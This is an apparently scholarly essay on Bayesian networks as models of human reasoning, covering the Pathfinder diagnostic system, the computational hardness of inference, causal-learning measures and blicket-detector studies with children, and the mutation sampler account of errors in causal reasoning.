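*An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions of Pathfinder. The simpler one assumed that all features were independent given the disease. This was false. In some diseases, for example, abundant follicles make damage to nearby sinuses much more likely. The other was a Bayesian network with arrows between related features. Both treated the diseases as values of a single variable, so a patient could have only one. This was reasonable because two diseases almost never occur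 in the same part of a lymph node. It also saved much work, since 60 diseases that could occur in any combination would give more than a billion billion possibilities.

The network contained 74,854 probabilities. Nathwani, the expert whose knowledge it encoded, had to estimate only 13,736 of them, and the program derived the rest. Building it took about 85 hours, compared with 48 hours for the simpler version.

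For the test, a less specialised pathologist entered her observations of 53 difficult cases, and Nathwani rated each version's probabilities from 0 to 10 without knowing which version had produced them. The network scored about one point higher on average, a difference that would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. It was clearly better in 12 cases and clearly worse in three. Links between features contributed to its advantage in eight of the 12, but the pathologist had observed features that depended on each other in only three of those eight. In the other five, the network did better because Nathwani had supplied better numbers. It was easier for him to estimate a cell's colour for a given disease when he could also assume the cell's type, because he no longer had to average over the types in his head.

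Heckerman and Nathwani used a measure based on the consequences of a wrong diagnosis for the patient. They found that the improvement was worth the additional 37 hours, and that the network was at least as accurate as Nathwani himself. The ratings are weaker evidence than this measure, because the judge had also supplied the knowledge and had learned more about some features between building the two versions. Even so, a large network of uncertain knowledge performed as well as a leading specialist, and a commercial version went into use.

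### How hard inference can get

Pathfinder's designers could choose assumptions that kept the calculation manageable, but no known method keeps it manageable for every network. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also provide fast methods for a huge family of search problems, such as timetabling, for which nobody has found one. A method counts as fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists for NP-hard problems, but nobody has proved this.

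Inference is hard because a network can encode a logical puzzle. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* uses the formula "not (A or B), and not C" as an example. A, B and C become variables without parents, each true with probability 0.5, and each connective becomes a variable whose probability table is its truth table. The formula is true only when A, B and C are all false, which is one of eight equally likely combinations, so its probability is 1/8. The probability of any formula encoded this way is above zero exactly when some combination satisfies it. A method that always calculated such probabilities quickly would therefore also quickly determine whether any given formula can be true, which is a standard NP-hard problem.

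Approximate answers are no easier to guarantee. An answer of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5, but in 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that guaranteeing any smaller error is NP-hard for probabilities conditional on evidence. This holds even with only one observed variable and no variable with more than three parents. *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) explains that random methods, which need only be right with high probability, do not avoid this difficulty unless a widely held conjecture is false.

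The evidence causes the difficulty. Without it, simulation can estimate a probability to within a fixed error in a number of runs that does not depend on the size of the network. With evidence, the program can keep only the runs that match it. Suppose the evidence is that a formula with 40 true-or-false variables is true, and only one combination of values satisfies it. The program would keep about one run in a trillion. If no combination satisfied the formula, it would run forever. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, point out that it is NP-hard even to find out whether the required number of runs is finite.

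### Does approximation rescue the Bayesian mind?

Bayesian modellers knew that exact inference was too hard for a brain, and many proposed that the mind approximates it. In 2011, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation does not solve the problem.

Their example is finding the most probable explanation, which is the combination of hypotheses with the highest probability given some observations. Many models of vision, language and social understanding include this task. If the pavement is slippery, the most probable of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler is that the sprinkler is on and it is not raining, with probability 0.42. With 30 possible causes there are about a billion combinations. Finding the most probable one is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the highest,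 or even one whose probability reaches a modest fixed level, such as 10%.

Modellers' approximate algorithms often run quickly and work well, but Kwisthout and colleagues argue that they do so only on inputs for which the task is already manageable. A model meant to cover every possible network is too broad, even if it treats the mind's method as approximate. The modeller has to say which networks people face and prove that inference in those networks is manageable. Kwisthout and colleagues think this can be done, so they ask Bayesians to narrow their models rather than give them up.

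The argument also applies to rivals of the Bayesian view. Checking whether a large set of beliefs is logically consistent is NP-hard too, so a mind that reasoned by unrestricted logic would face the same difficulty.

### Restricted networks

The natural reply is that people deal only with easy networks. Exact inference is fast when treewidth is small. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag proved that, under a standard conjecture, no method can be fast on all networks of large treewidth. So the reply works only if people's networks have small treewidth or some other feature that makes inference fast.

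Pearl had already suggested why they might. People constantly invent hidden causes, such as a disease behind a set of symptoms or a motive behind a set of actions. If the symptoms are independent given the disease, the network becomes a tree, and message passing works in a single pass. Pearl conjectured that this saving drives people to look for hidden causes. The simpler version of Pathfinder was a tree of this kind, and it scored about one point out of ten lower than the fuller version, which gives a rough idea of the loss from such a simplification. A mind might well accept a loss of that size in exchange for speed.

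Another restriction is on the probabilities themselves. Dagum and Luby (1997) showed in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* that approximation is fast if no conditional probability is extreme and few variables are observed. How extreme they are depends on how much the probability of any one value can change with its parents. In the rain network, the probability of a dry pavement changes most, falling from 0.9 to 0.018, a ratio of 50. A puzzle like the formula above needs probabilities of 0 and 1, so its ratio has no limit. This restriction suits noisy perception better than general knowledge, which is full of near certainties, such as the fact that someone in Paris is not in Rome.

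I find the restricted-network reply the most promising, but it still needs to be checked in particular domains. One example of such a check is a complexity analysis of a Bayesian model of how people infer others' goals. Inference in that model is hard when a person may be pursuing many goals at once, unless one combination of goals is far more probable than the others. Experimenters can test whether observers struggle in the cases where the model predicts they should.

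### Rough answers

Another reply is that people do not need accurate answers. However, *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* examines several looser versions of the problem and finds that most are still hard. The only version that becomes easier allows a proportional error and a small chance of failure, and it is easier only for a program that can call on a solver for NP-hard problems.

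These hardness proofs concern guarantees, so they don't rule out that the mind might use a method that usually does well and sometimes goes badly wrong, as people do. But the claim that the mind approximates Bayes' rule would then hold only for the problems on which the method does well, and the modeller still has to identify those problems. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, considers it a mistake to describe the mind as approximating Bayesian rationality, given a reasonable understanding of approximation. Levy is more sympathetic, at least methodologically, to the view that the brain is rational within its limited resources. That view is easier to test if the modeller specifies which method the brain uses, since a mind that draws only a few samples, for example, should make characteristic errors.

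### Probabilistic circuits

Recent work in AI builds the restriction into the format itself. A probabilistic circuit is a network of additions and multiplications that represents a joint distribution. For the season, rain and sprinkler, a small circuit calculates the probability of rain with the sprinkler on:

0.5 × (0.35 × 0.05) + 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.55) = 0.0225

Each product combines factors for different variables, and each sum combines terms that cover the same variables, so one can ignore a variable by replacing its factors with 1. Ignoring the sprinkler gives the probability of rain, 0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.2. Ignoring rain gives the probability that the sprinkler is on, 0.3. Dividing the probability of both, 0.0225, by 0.3 gives a belief in rain of 0.075 when the sprinkler is on.

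Peharz (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* that circuits answer such questions exactly in one or a few passes, with about as much computation as running a neural network of the same kind. An ordinary neural classifier is also fast, but it learns to answer only one question, such as which disease goes with a set of symptoms. A circuit can also predict one symptom from the others, because it represents the joint distribution over diseases and symptoms.

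Circuits do not overturn the hardness results. A quick way to turn every Bayesian network into a small circuit would make inference easy in every network, so if the standard conjectures are right, some networks cannot be converted this way. Circuits do provide a working example of the restricted-network reply, because a circuit can learn a rich distribution from data and still answer every question about single variables quickly. Peharz offers circuits as a tool for rational AI, not as a model of people. Unlike the named variables of a Bayesian network, the additions and multiplications in a learned circuit need not match any concept that a person would recognise.

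## How people learn causal links from few observations

Someone who infers rain from a wet pavement already knows that rain wets pavements. People learn most links like this from experience, often from a few cases. A learner can ask whether a link exists or how strong it is. In a Bayesian network, the first question is whether to draw an arrow, and the second is about the probabilities that go with it. A drug that cures one extra patient in a thousand has a weak effect, but a large enough trial can leave little doubt that the effect is real. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2005) argued in *Structure and strength in causal induction* that the leading models of causal learning measured only strength, while people were often judging whether there was a link at all.

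### Measuring a link

Suppose researchers inject eight mice with a chemical, and a certain gene then becomes active in six of them. The gene also becomes active in two of eight mice that were not injected. The simplest measure of how strongly the chemical affects the gene is the difference in rates, 6/8 − 2/8 = 0.5.

This measure ignores how many cases the cause could have changed. Griffiths and Tenenbaum compare two experiments on whether a chemical makes mice express a gene, each with 60 untreated and 60 treated mice. In the first, 30 untreated and 36 treated mice express the gene. In the second, 54 untreated and all 60 treated mice do. The difference in proportions is 0.1 in both experiments. But the first chemical seems to have changed only six of the 30 mice that would not have expressed the gene without it, while the second seems to have changed all six such mice.

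In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a measure that corrects for this, called causal power:

causal power = (P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)) / (1 − P(effect | no cause))

Causal power estimates the strength of a cause in a noisy-OR. It is 0.2 for the first chemical, 1 for the second, and 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, for the groups of eight. In the pavement network, with the sprinkler off, rain raises the probability of a wet pavement from 0.1 to 0.91. Dividing the difference, 0.81, by 1 − 0.1 gives 0.9, the strength that rain had in that network.

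Neither measure depends on the number of cases. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's alternative, causal support, does:

causal support = log (P(data | link) / P(data | no link))

Positive values favour a link and negative values count against it. The two probabilities depend on the unknown strengths, and Griffiths and Tenenbaum treat every strength from 0 to 1 as equally probable in advance. If a doctor treats one patient and the patient recovers, the probability of that recovery without a link is the background rate, which averages 1/2. With a link, the patient stays ill only if both the background causes and the treatment fail, which has an average probability of 1/4, so the probability of recovery is 3/4. The ratio is 1.5, and its natural logarithm is 0.41. The other two measures are undefined here because they require untreated patients for comparison.

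For the groups of eight mice, the data are about five times as probable with a link as without one. Someone who started at even odds should now be 83% confident that the chemical affects the gene. With ten times as many mice and the same rates, the ratio is over 200 million.

| With the cause | Without the cause | Difference in rates | Causal power | Causal support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.6 |
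| 60 of 80 | 20 of 80 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 19.3 |

The measures can diverge widely. During a fever outbreak that affected 16 people, the eighteenth-century ship's surgeon James Currie treated seven with cold water, and all seven recovered. Two of the other nine died. The water's causal power is 1, the highest possible value, but the data are only about 2.6 times as probable if the water helped as if it did not.

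### How well the measures match people's ratings

Griffiths and Tenenbaum tested the measures on two sets of ratings that researchers had used on opposite sides of a debate about the first two measures. In an experiment by Buehner and Cheng, people saw 16 cases one at a time and rated how strongly a chemical caused a gene to be expressed. Lober and Shanks gave people summaries of larger samples. Griffiths and Tenenbaum also surveyed 108 students, who rated studies with 100 mice in each group. The table shows correlations with the average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match. The chi-squared test is a standard way to check whether two variables are related.

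| | Buehner and Cheng | Lober and Shanks | Griffiths and Tenenbaum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 0.889 | 0.980 | 0.943 |
| Causal power | 0.881 | 0.581 | 0.660 |
| Causal support | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.952 |
| Chi-squared | 0.889 | 0.993 | 0.965 |

The overall correlations are less informative than the patterns that only some of the measures predict. When the effect is equally common with and without the cause, the difference in rates is always zero, but people give higher ratings when all 16 mice express the gene than when none do. Causal support explains this because an injection cannot make the effect more common if every untreated mouse already expresses the gene, so the result is no evidence either way. If no mouse in either group expresses it, the chemical failed in all eight treated mice, which is evidence against a causal link.

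When the difference was always 0.4, the students also rated a rise from 30 to 70 mice lower than a rise from 0 to 40 or from 60 to 100. Causal power increases steadily across these cases, from 0.4 to 0.57 to 1, but causal support dips in the middle because chance produces larger swings when the background rate is near one half. The dip in ratings suggests that people judge whether a causal link exists rather than how strong it is. It doesn't show that they do this by comparing networks, because the chi-squared test predicts the same dip and fits the ratings slightly better.

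Causal support and chi-squared differ more clearly when the effect never occurs. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 20 people to rank cards describing studies of different sizes. When no mice expressed the gene, 16 ranked a link as less likely the larger the study, which causal support predicts but chi-squared does not. When half the treated mice and no untreated ones expressed it, 17 ranked a link as more likely in larger studies. But an earlier experiment by White found no significant effect of the total number of cases on ratings. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that ratings hide the effect because people can give two studies the same number. Ranking may exaggerate it, though, by forcing people to find some difference between the cards.

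People's answers also depend on the question. When researchers asked how probable it was that a mouse not yet expressing the gene would do so after an injection, answers came closer to causal power, as one would expect from a question about causal strength.

The assumption that all strengths are equally probable is itself a prior, and probably the wrong one. Lu and colleagues (2008) found that judgments about whether a link exists depend more on causal power and the background rate, and less on sample size, than a model with this prior predicts. Their own model is also Bayesian, but it fits better because it assumes that people expect causes to be few and strong. People might have learned this expectation or been born with it.

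### Children and the blicket detector

Young children cannot rate evidence from 0 to 100, so Alison Gopnik and colleagues built a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called "blickets", touch it. An experimenter secretly controls the box, but neither children nor adults guess this.

In a 2001 study by Gopnik and colleagues, three- and four-year-olds saw block A activate the box and block B fail to do so. The experimenter then put both blocks on the box twice, and it lit up both times. The children called A a blicket 96% of the time and B 41% of the time, although the box had lit up in two of B's three trials. In a comparison task, the box again lit up in two of B's three trials, but B was alone each time, and the children called it a blicket 81.5% of the time. So they did more than count how often the box lit up with B on it. Their answers fit the idea that B makes no difference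 once A is on the box, the kind of conditional independence that a missing arrow represents.

The children could also act on what they had learned. In another version, the experimenter put B on the box and nothing happened. The experimenter then put A on, which started the music, and added B again. Asked to make the music stop, 75% of the children removed only A, although nobody had shown them that removing a block would stop it. If they had merely associated A with the word "blicket", they would have had no reason to do this.

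A 2004 study by David Sobel, Joshua Tenenbaum and Gopnik tested whether children revise a belief about a block without seeing it again. Blocks A and B activated the box together, and then the experimenters placed A on it alone. If A failed, three- and four-year-olds always said that B was a blicket. If A succeeded, they said this only 31% of the time. Psychologists call the second result backward blocking, an example of explaining away. If half of all blocks are blickets, three equally probable possibilities remain after the two blocks activate the box together: only A is a blicket, only B is, or both are. B is a blicket in two of them, so the probability that B is a blicket rises from 50% to 67%. When A activates the box alone, this rules out the possibility that only B is a blicket, and the probability returns to 50%.

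This result is a problem for a well-known associative rule from 1972, under which a trial changes the associations only of the objects that are present, so what A does alone should not affect judgments about B. Later versions of the rule also weaken the associations of absent objects, and these do predict backward blocking. The Bayesian model also predicts that the judged probability that B is a blicket should return to the proportion of blocks that are blickets. Sobel (2011) describes a test in which children first learned that blickets were either rare or common. After A had worked alone, four-year-olds called B a blicket about 20% of the time if blickets were rare and about 80% if they were common. Three-year-olds did so about 80% of the time in both cases. Even the four-year-olds' answers are not decisive, because a child who forgot the joint trial and guessed from how common blickets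 were would answer the same way.

The original test also could not show that children had lowered their belief in B. If A fails after the pair has worked, B must be a blicket, so a child who drew only this conclusion would still judge B differently in the two conditions. McCormack, Butterfill and colleagues (2009) used a stricter comparison, in which the second object to work alone was not part of the pair. Five- and six-year-olds showed blocking, but four-year-olds did not.

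Adding more objects makes the task harder. In *Don’t throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, Benton, Kamper and colleagues (2024) showed five- and six-year-olds three objects that activated a machine together. When one of them then worked alone, children became less likely to call the other two blickets than in a comparison with an unrelated object. When two of the three worked together, children showed no such change. Benton and colleagues point out that a Bayesian learner who considers every combination of blickets has four hypotheses for two objects and 16 for four, while an associative learner needs only one number per object. They conclude that children fall back on associations when a task becomes demanding.

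Their associative model did fit better overall, but only slightly. Its typical error was 0.15 against the Bayesian model's 0.17 in the first experiment, and 0.13 against 0.16 in the second. On the trials where children had a reason to revise their beliefs, the models tied in the first experiment and the Bayesian model did better in the second. The lack of change in children's answers in the second experiment is also weak evidence against the Bayesian model, because Bayes' rule predicts only a small change. If half of all objects are blickets, the probability that the third object is a blicket should fall from 57% to 50%. The first experiment is a bigger problem for the Bayesian model, because it predicts an equally small fall there but the children's answers changed much more.

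### Watching and acting

In the blicket experiments, blocks clearly affect the box and not the reverse, but often the causal structure is less clear. Someone who sleeps badly after drinking wine, and drinks wine mostly at parties, may wonder whether the wine or the party keeps her awake. She could wait for evenings with one and not the other, or she could drink wine at home. Deciding to drink at home is an intervention, which cuts the arrow from parties to wine, so if she then sleeps badly, parties cannot be the reason. The experiment would fail if she tried it only on nights when she was already tense, because her decision would then be related to another cause of insomnia.

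Intervention can also distinguish networks that observation cannot, as with fire and smoke. The chains X → Y → Z and Z → Y → X fit any set of observations equally well, but changing X affects Z only in the first.

In 2003 Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked adults to work out causal structures from observation alone. The adults had some success, and did much better when they could also intervene and see what happened. This fits the network account, in which interventions provide information that observations lack. But in experiments that David Lagnado and Steven Sloman published in 2004, people learned a causal chain better by intervening even when the difference in information could not explain the advantage. The results suggested that they used timing as a cue, treating whatever changed after their action as its effect. Intervening may therefore help people learn even if they do not represent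 an intervention as cutting a variable off from its usual causes.

A 2005 study by Michael Waldmann and York Hagmayer provides stronger evidence that people distinguish observing an event from causing it. Learners knew how the causal links ran but only observed cases, without acting on the system. They then predicted what would follow if someone observed a certain event or brought it about. Their predictions differed in the way a causal network requires, and also depended on how strong the links had been in the observed cases. They could not have relied on the timing of events after their own interventions, since they had never intervened. But because they had not discovered the structure themselves, the study is clearer evidence that people can use a causal network than that they can learn one.

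### Building a network link by link

Finding a whole causal network is much harder than judging one link. There are 25 possible networks for three variables and 29,281 for five. A learner who followed Bayes' rule exactly would have to give each network a probability and revise them all after every observation.

In 2009 Philip Fernbach and Sloman proposed that people instead use the cues in each trial to judge individual links, and keep only one hypothesis about the overall structure in mind. Suppose a learner switches on light A, and lights B and C come on as well. The simplest conclusion is that A affects both, but A may directly affect only B, which then turns on C. To find out, the learner would have to hold B off and switch on A again. Someone who draws an arrow from A to everything that follows it will often include links that do not exist. Fernbach and Sloman's participants did add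 such links, and the order in which they saw the evidence affected their conclusions. Before training, a model of this local method matched their answers better than a Bayesian model of structure learning did. Training reduced the errors.

In 2017, Neil Bramley and colleagues proposed a related model in which a learner holds a single network and considers small changes to it as new evidence arrives, usually keeping most of it. They compare this to Otto Neurath's image of sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one plank at a time. The model is based on algorithms that computer scientists use to approximate Bayesian inference, and three experiments supported it. Critics of the claim that the mind approximates Bayes' rule want its proponents to specify the steps and predict the errors. This model does both, and one error it predicts is sticking with an early guess for too long.

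Bramley's learner keeps one network in mind at a time, not a posterior over networks, and may have good reason to prefer that network without knowing how probable it is. Fernbach and Sloman's learner may have something closer to a list of links. In a true chain from A through B to C, A is irrelevant to C once B is known. Someone who learns each link separately may add an arrow from A to C, and so wrongly treat A as relevant to C even when B is known. Most studies of causal learning cannot detect this error, because they involve one candidate cause and one effect, or a few blocks that all act directly on the same box. They support the claim that people learn directed links and use them to choose actions, but not the stronger claim that people store the links as a Bayesian network, with all the independence relations it implies.

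### What the learner already has to represent

Every model described so far starts with a list of possible causes and effects. In the blicket task, the model is given the hypotheses that each block does or does not activate the box, and only has to infer which are true. Wu (2026) argues in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* that changing the probabilities of such hypotheses does not explain how a learner came to understand them. Someone who glimpses a piece of cloth by candlelight may become more confident that it is green and less confident that it is blue, but the glimpse does not teach her what green and blue are. Wu thinks the same is true of causation, and draws on the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that the idea of a necessary connection comes from feeling our minds pass from one event to another after we have seen the second follow the first many times.

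Some Bayesian models explain part of what Wu wants explained. In 2011 Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Tenenbaum described a learner that starts with logic, statistical dependence, some perceptual cues and a symbol that has no meaning at first. By finding laws that fit its observations, the learner gives the symbol the role of an intervention. Wu accepts that this is real learning, but replies that the model does not explain where the perceptual cues come from or why a causal connection feels compelling. Infants may have such cues early. In a 1987 study by Alan Leslie and Stephanie Keeble, infants reacted differently to a reversal of roles in a collision than to the same reversal in a similar event with a delay.

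Wu also discusses a 2025 proposal by Joshua Rule and Steven Piantadosi about another way learning could extend what a person can represent. A learner may be able in principle to build a concept from simpler ones but find this too difficult in practice. Experience can make useful combinations easier to reach. This explains how learners come to use a concept, but they must already have the simpler ones.

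Wu also shows that a correct belief does not guarantee the ability to use it. Suppose a hidden setting determines whether the right response to a digit, 0 or 1, is to copy or flip it. Two systems learn the setting from one example, and both report its probability correctly. One uses the setting to respond to new digits, while the other always copies and fails when it should flip. A test that asked only for the probability would not reveal this difference. The children who stopped the music passed a better test, because they used what they had learned in an action they had never seen. But the experimenter had told them that blickets make the machine go, so the task does not show how they came to understand what it means for one thing to make another happen.

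## Whether people reason about causes as a network prescribes

Experimenters can test whether people respect a network's independence relations by teaching them the network directly instead of having them learn it from observation. In these experiments, people's answers follow the network's arrows in many ways, but two errors recur.

### The standard experiment

Rehder (2025) explains in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* that students first read about a small causal system in economics, meteorology or sociology. In the economics version, interest rates are normal or low, trade deficits normal or small, and retirement savings normal or high. The students read that low interest rates cause small trade deficits, because cheap loans let firms invest in new technology and sell cheaper products abroad. They also read that low interest rates cause high retirement savings. Then they answer questions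 on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how probable a small trade deficit is in an economy with low interest rates and normal savings.

Experimenters pick these subjects because most students know little about them. As a further precaution, they tell some students that high urbanisation causes high social mobility and others that it causes low mobility. Neither the subject nor the version students were told has noticeably changed their answers.

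In the economics example, interest rates are a common cause. By the Markov condition, once a student knows that rates are low, savings should make no difference to the probability of a small deficit. Other versions of the task use a chain, or a common effect, in which two causes act independently on the same variable. Like rain and the sprinkler, the two causes should be unrelated until the effect is known. Evidence for one should then make the other less likely, the pattern called explaining away.

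People's answers to questions about causes often fit a network. In a 2017 experiment by Rehder and Waldmann, reported in *Failures of explaining away and screening off*, 48 students answered 11 questions about an effect with more than one cause. They judged the effect more probable when more of its causes were present. Dettki (2025), in *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs*, fitted a noisy-OR network to the answers and tested how well it predicted the answers to each question from those to the other ten. The predictions accounted for about 94% of the variation in the answers.

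### Two errors that recur

A Markov violation is a judgment that treats two variables as related when the Markov condition implies they are independent. The 48 students judged one cause more probable when the other was present, although they knew nothing about the effect. In common-cause and chain networks, people also raise or lower their answers based on a variable that should be irrelevant. Rehder counts more than a dozen studies with this result. In the 2025 experiment, the average violation was 9.6 points on the 100-point scale when every cause made its effect more likely.

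People also explain away too little. When the effect was present, the 48 students rated one cause only 9 points less probable if the other cause was present than if it was absent. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, fitted a network to each student's answers. A network with the average fitted parameters would give a difference of about 18 points. *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* (Cruz, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) describes the same tendency across the literature.

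Weak explaining away can be correct. Suppose each of two causes is present half the time and has a strength of 0.5. If nothing else can produce the effect and the effect occurs, the probability of the first cause is 100% when the second is absent and 60% when it is present. If the effect happens half the time even without either cause, those probabilities are 60% and 54%. The students had no information about how often the effect occurred without its causes, so those who thought it often did were right to explain away only a little.

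Kolvoort, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, ruled out this explanation by describing the links and also showing participants 32 cases from each system, which fixed the correct probabilities. In the common-effect system, the effect never occurred without a cause, so if the effect was present and one cause was absent, the other cause had to be present. The table shows how participants' answers changed, in percentage points, compared with when they were not told whether the other cause was present.

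| What participants learned, with the effect present | Correct change | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| The other cause is absent | +28.6 | +0.5 |
| The other cause is present | −11.4 | +4.9 |

On average, these participants did not explain away at all. They also violated the Markov condition in all three structures, so seeing cases does not correct either error.

### Hidden causes and association

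One explanation is that people reason correctly about a larger network than the one they were taught. Suppose a student thinks that a financial crisis, which happens one time in ten, would stop low interest rates from causing either a small deficit or high savings. Otherwise low rates produce each effect 80% of the time. When rates are low, the probability of a small deficit is 72%. It rises to 80% if savings are also high, because then there is no crisis, and falls to 51% if savings are normal, because a crisis is then more likely. These probabilities violate the Markov condition in the three-variable network but satisfy it once the crisis is included.

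There is some direct evidence that people think like this. Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman found in 2013 that people were less likely to treat two effects as independent, given their common cause, when the cause seemed to produce both through the same mechanism. Such assumptions can also weaken explaining away. If people think two causes produce an effect only in combination, finding one of them should make the other more probable.

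A factor that blocks the links should matter only when the cause is present, since an absent cause has no influence to block. The results from Kolvoort and colleagues partly fit this. In common causes and chains, violations were larger when the middle variable was present, and in a second experiment there were none when it was absent. But in an earlier common-cause study that Rehder describes, students violated the condition in both situations, so blocking factors cannot explain all the violations. Researchers can also invent hidden causes to fit almost any set of answers, so the explanation is weak unless they find out separately what people assume.

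Rehder and Waldmann proposed a simpler explanation, the rich-get-richer principle, in which people treat the presence of one variable in a system as a reason to expect the others. This accounts for Markov violations and would also counteract explaining away.

Association cannot fully explain how people reason about causes, though, because they distinguish observing a variable from setting it, as they did in Waldmann and Hagmayer's 2005 study. But when a doctor had set the level of one substance in a patient's blood by injection, participants still used that level a little to predict another substance with the same underlying cause. In a causal network, the injected level is no evidence about the other substance, so people seem to rely partly on association even when they use the network's arrows correctly.

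### The mutation sampler

Davis and Rehder, in *A Process Model of Causal Reasoning* (2020), try to explain both the successes and the errors in people's causal reasoning with a single procedure, the mutation sampler. They assume that people have a causal network in mind but answer questions by imagining a few concrete cases, starting from typical ones. Other psychologists have proposed that people also use sampling to make judgments that do not involve causes.

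The 32 cases that Kolvoort and colleagues used for a common cause can show how the sampler works. With low interest rates, nine economies have both a small deficit and high savings, three have only the small deficit, three have only the high savings and one has neither. With normal rates the pattern reverses, and nine have neither effect while one has both. Given low rates, the correct probability of a small deficit is 12 out of 16, or 75%, whether savings are high or normal.

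1. It starts either from the case in which all three variables are unusual or from the one in which all three are normal. In both cases the cause and its effects go together, so they come to mind easily, even for someone who ignores how strong the links are and which way they point.
2. It picks one variable at random and imagines it changed. From the all-unusual case, it might change savings from high to normal. The new case is a third as probable as the old one, because three economies fit it instead of nine.
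3. If the new case is at least as probable, the sampler moves there. If it is less probable, the sampler moves with a probability equal to the ratio, here one third. Otherwise it stays and counts the old case again.
4. It repeats this for a limited number of samples and answers from the counts. To judge a small deficit given low rates and high savings, it takes the visits to cases with low rates and high savings, and works out in what share of them the deficit was small.

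The counts match the true probabilities when there are enough samples, but with only a few they include too many visits to the starting cases. Because one starting case has both a small deficit and high savings, the extra visits make these two effects look related even when rates are known. The table gives the judged probability of a small deficit when rates are low, calculated from the average number of visits over many runs.

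| Number of samples | Savings high | Savings normal | Markov violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 75% | 12 points |
| 8 | 82% | 75% | 7 points |
| 32 | 77% | 75% | 2 points |
| Unlimited | 75% | 75% | None |

The same bias weakens explaining away. When two causes share an effect, the starting case in which every variable has its unusual value includes both causes and the effect, so the sampler overestimates how often the causes occur together.

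To compare two cases that differ in one variable, the procedure needs only the stored probabilities for that variable and its direct effects, so it never builds the whole joint distribution. Davis and Rehder calculate that 12 samples from a five-variable network visit about five of its 32 possible states on average. The sampler is therefore a concrete proposal at the algorithmic level, and it meets the demand that an approximate Bayesian account predict specific mistakes. In this proposal, people do store a causal network, and their errors come from how they use it.

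Davis and Rehder compared the sampler with exact network reasoning in 19 experimental conditions, with 690 participants. The sampler fitted better in all 19, even after a penalty for its one additional parameter, the average number of samples. In a more direct test, they asked 120 students to distribute 50 pennies among the eight possible cases of a three-variable system to show how often each should occur. In the common-effect version, the students made the two causes positively related, although independent causes should be unrelated, and the sampler fitted their distributions much better than the exact network did. In the common-cause version, the effects were also related where they should not have been, but the exact network fitted better after the penalty.

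The model has some flexibility to fit different results because the number of samples can vary. Estimates range from about 4 for Rehder and Waldmann's students to about 17 in Rehder's 2025 experiment. This flexibility would be less of a concern if the number could be predicted from something independent, such as how much time people have.

### Answering against the clock

If people reason by drawing samples, those in a hurry should draw fewer and so make larger errors. Kolvoort and colleagues gave participants 6, 9 or 20 seconds per question. The average distance from the correct answer rose from 12.6 points with 20 seconds to 14.5 with 6, but Markov violations and weak explaining away stayed the same. For Markov violations in common causes and chains, the data were more than 100 times likelier if the deadline had no effect than if it had one.

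Accuracy seems to fall mainly because answers drift towards the middle of the scale. In a second experiment, which replicated the main results, participants also reported how confident they were. They were less sure of answers close to 50%, but confidence had no consistent relation to Markov violations or explaining away, so guessing does not seem to cause these two errors.

A weakness of the experiments is that Kolvoort and colleagues excluded anyone whose average error was above 18 points, the average a person would get by answering 50% every time. This removed 15 of the 41 participants in the first experiment and 20 of the 37 in the second. The results therefore describe only the participants who understood the task, though even they did not explain away.

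The sampler could still be correct if people draw a small, fixed number of samples in well under six seconds, but that number would then be a habit rather than a response to limited time. Theories based on mental shortcuts have a similar problem, because people usually rely on shortcuts more when rushed. An explanation based on what people believe about the system, such as that it has hidden causes, fits better, since a deadline need not change those beliefs.

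### Changing one link

Rehder's 2025 experiment favours the sampler. It used four variables arranged in a diamond, where X causes A and B, and A and B each cause Z. If X is known and nothing is known about Z, A and B should be independent. For half of the 112 students, every cause made its effect more likely. For the other half, one of the two links into Z was inhibitory, so that cause made Z less likely. These students read, for example, that high retirement savings prevent high job mobility. Each student answered 32 questions, with the causal links listed on the screen throughout.

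When all the links were positive, the sampler could start from the cases with all four variables present or all four absent. With one inhibitory link, no case is consistent with all four links. If X produces A and B, for instance, A should prevent Z while B should produce it. Rehder reasoned that people would then have no typical case to start from, and that without one the sampler should produce no Markov violations.

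The average violation was 9.6 points when all the links were positive. It fell to 2.5 points whether the inhibitory link came from A or from B, and neither group's average differed reliably from zero. The drop is clear, but each inhibitory group had fewer than 30 students, so a small violation could have gone undetected.

Hidden causes do not easily explain this result. The links from X to A and B were the same in every group, so a hidden factor that connected A and B should have done so in every group. The result also counts against the simplest form of the rich-get-richer principle, under which the presence of A should still have made B seem more likely.

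A more elaborate associative account could still work if belief spread along every link regardless of direction and inhibitory links reversed the sign of its influence. The path from A to B through X would then create a positive association between them, the path through Z would create a negative one, and the two might cancel. This account would also fit an earlier result of Rehder's with a common cause of two effects. When one link was inhibitory, Markov violations changed sign, and when both were, the violations became positive again. The sampler also predicts this pattern, because its starting cases change with the links, so the experiments do not distinguish the two accounts.

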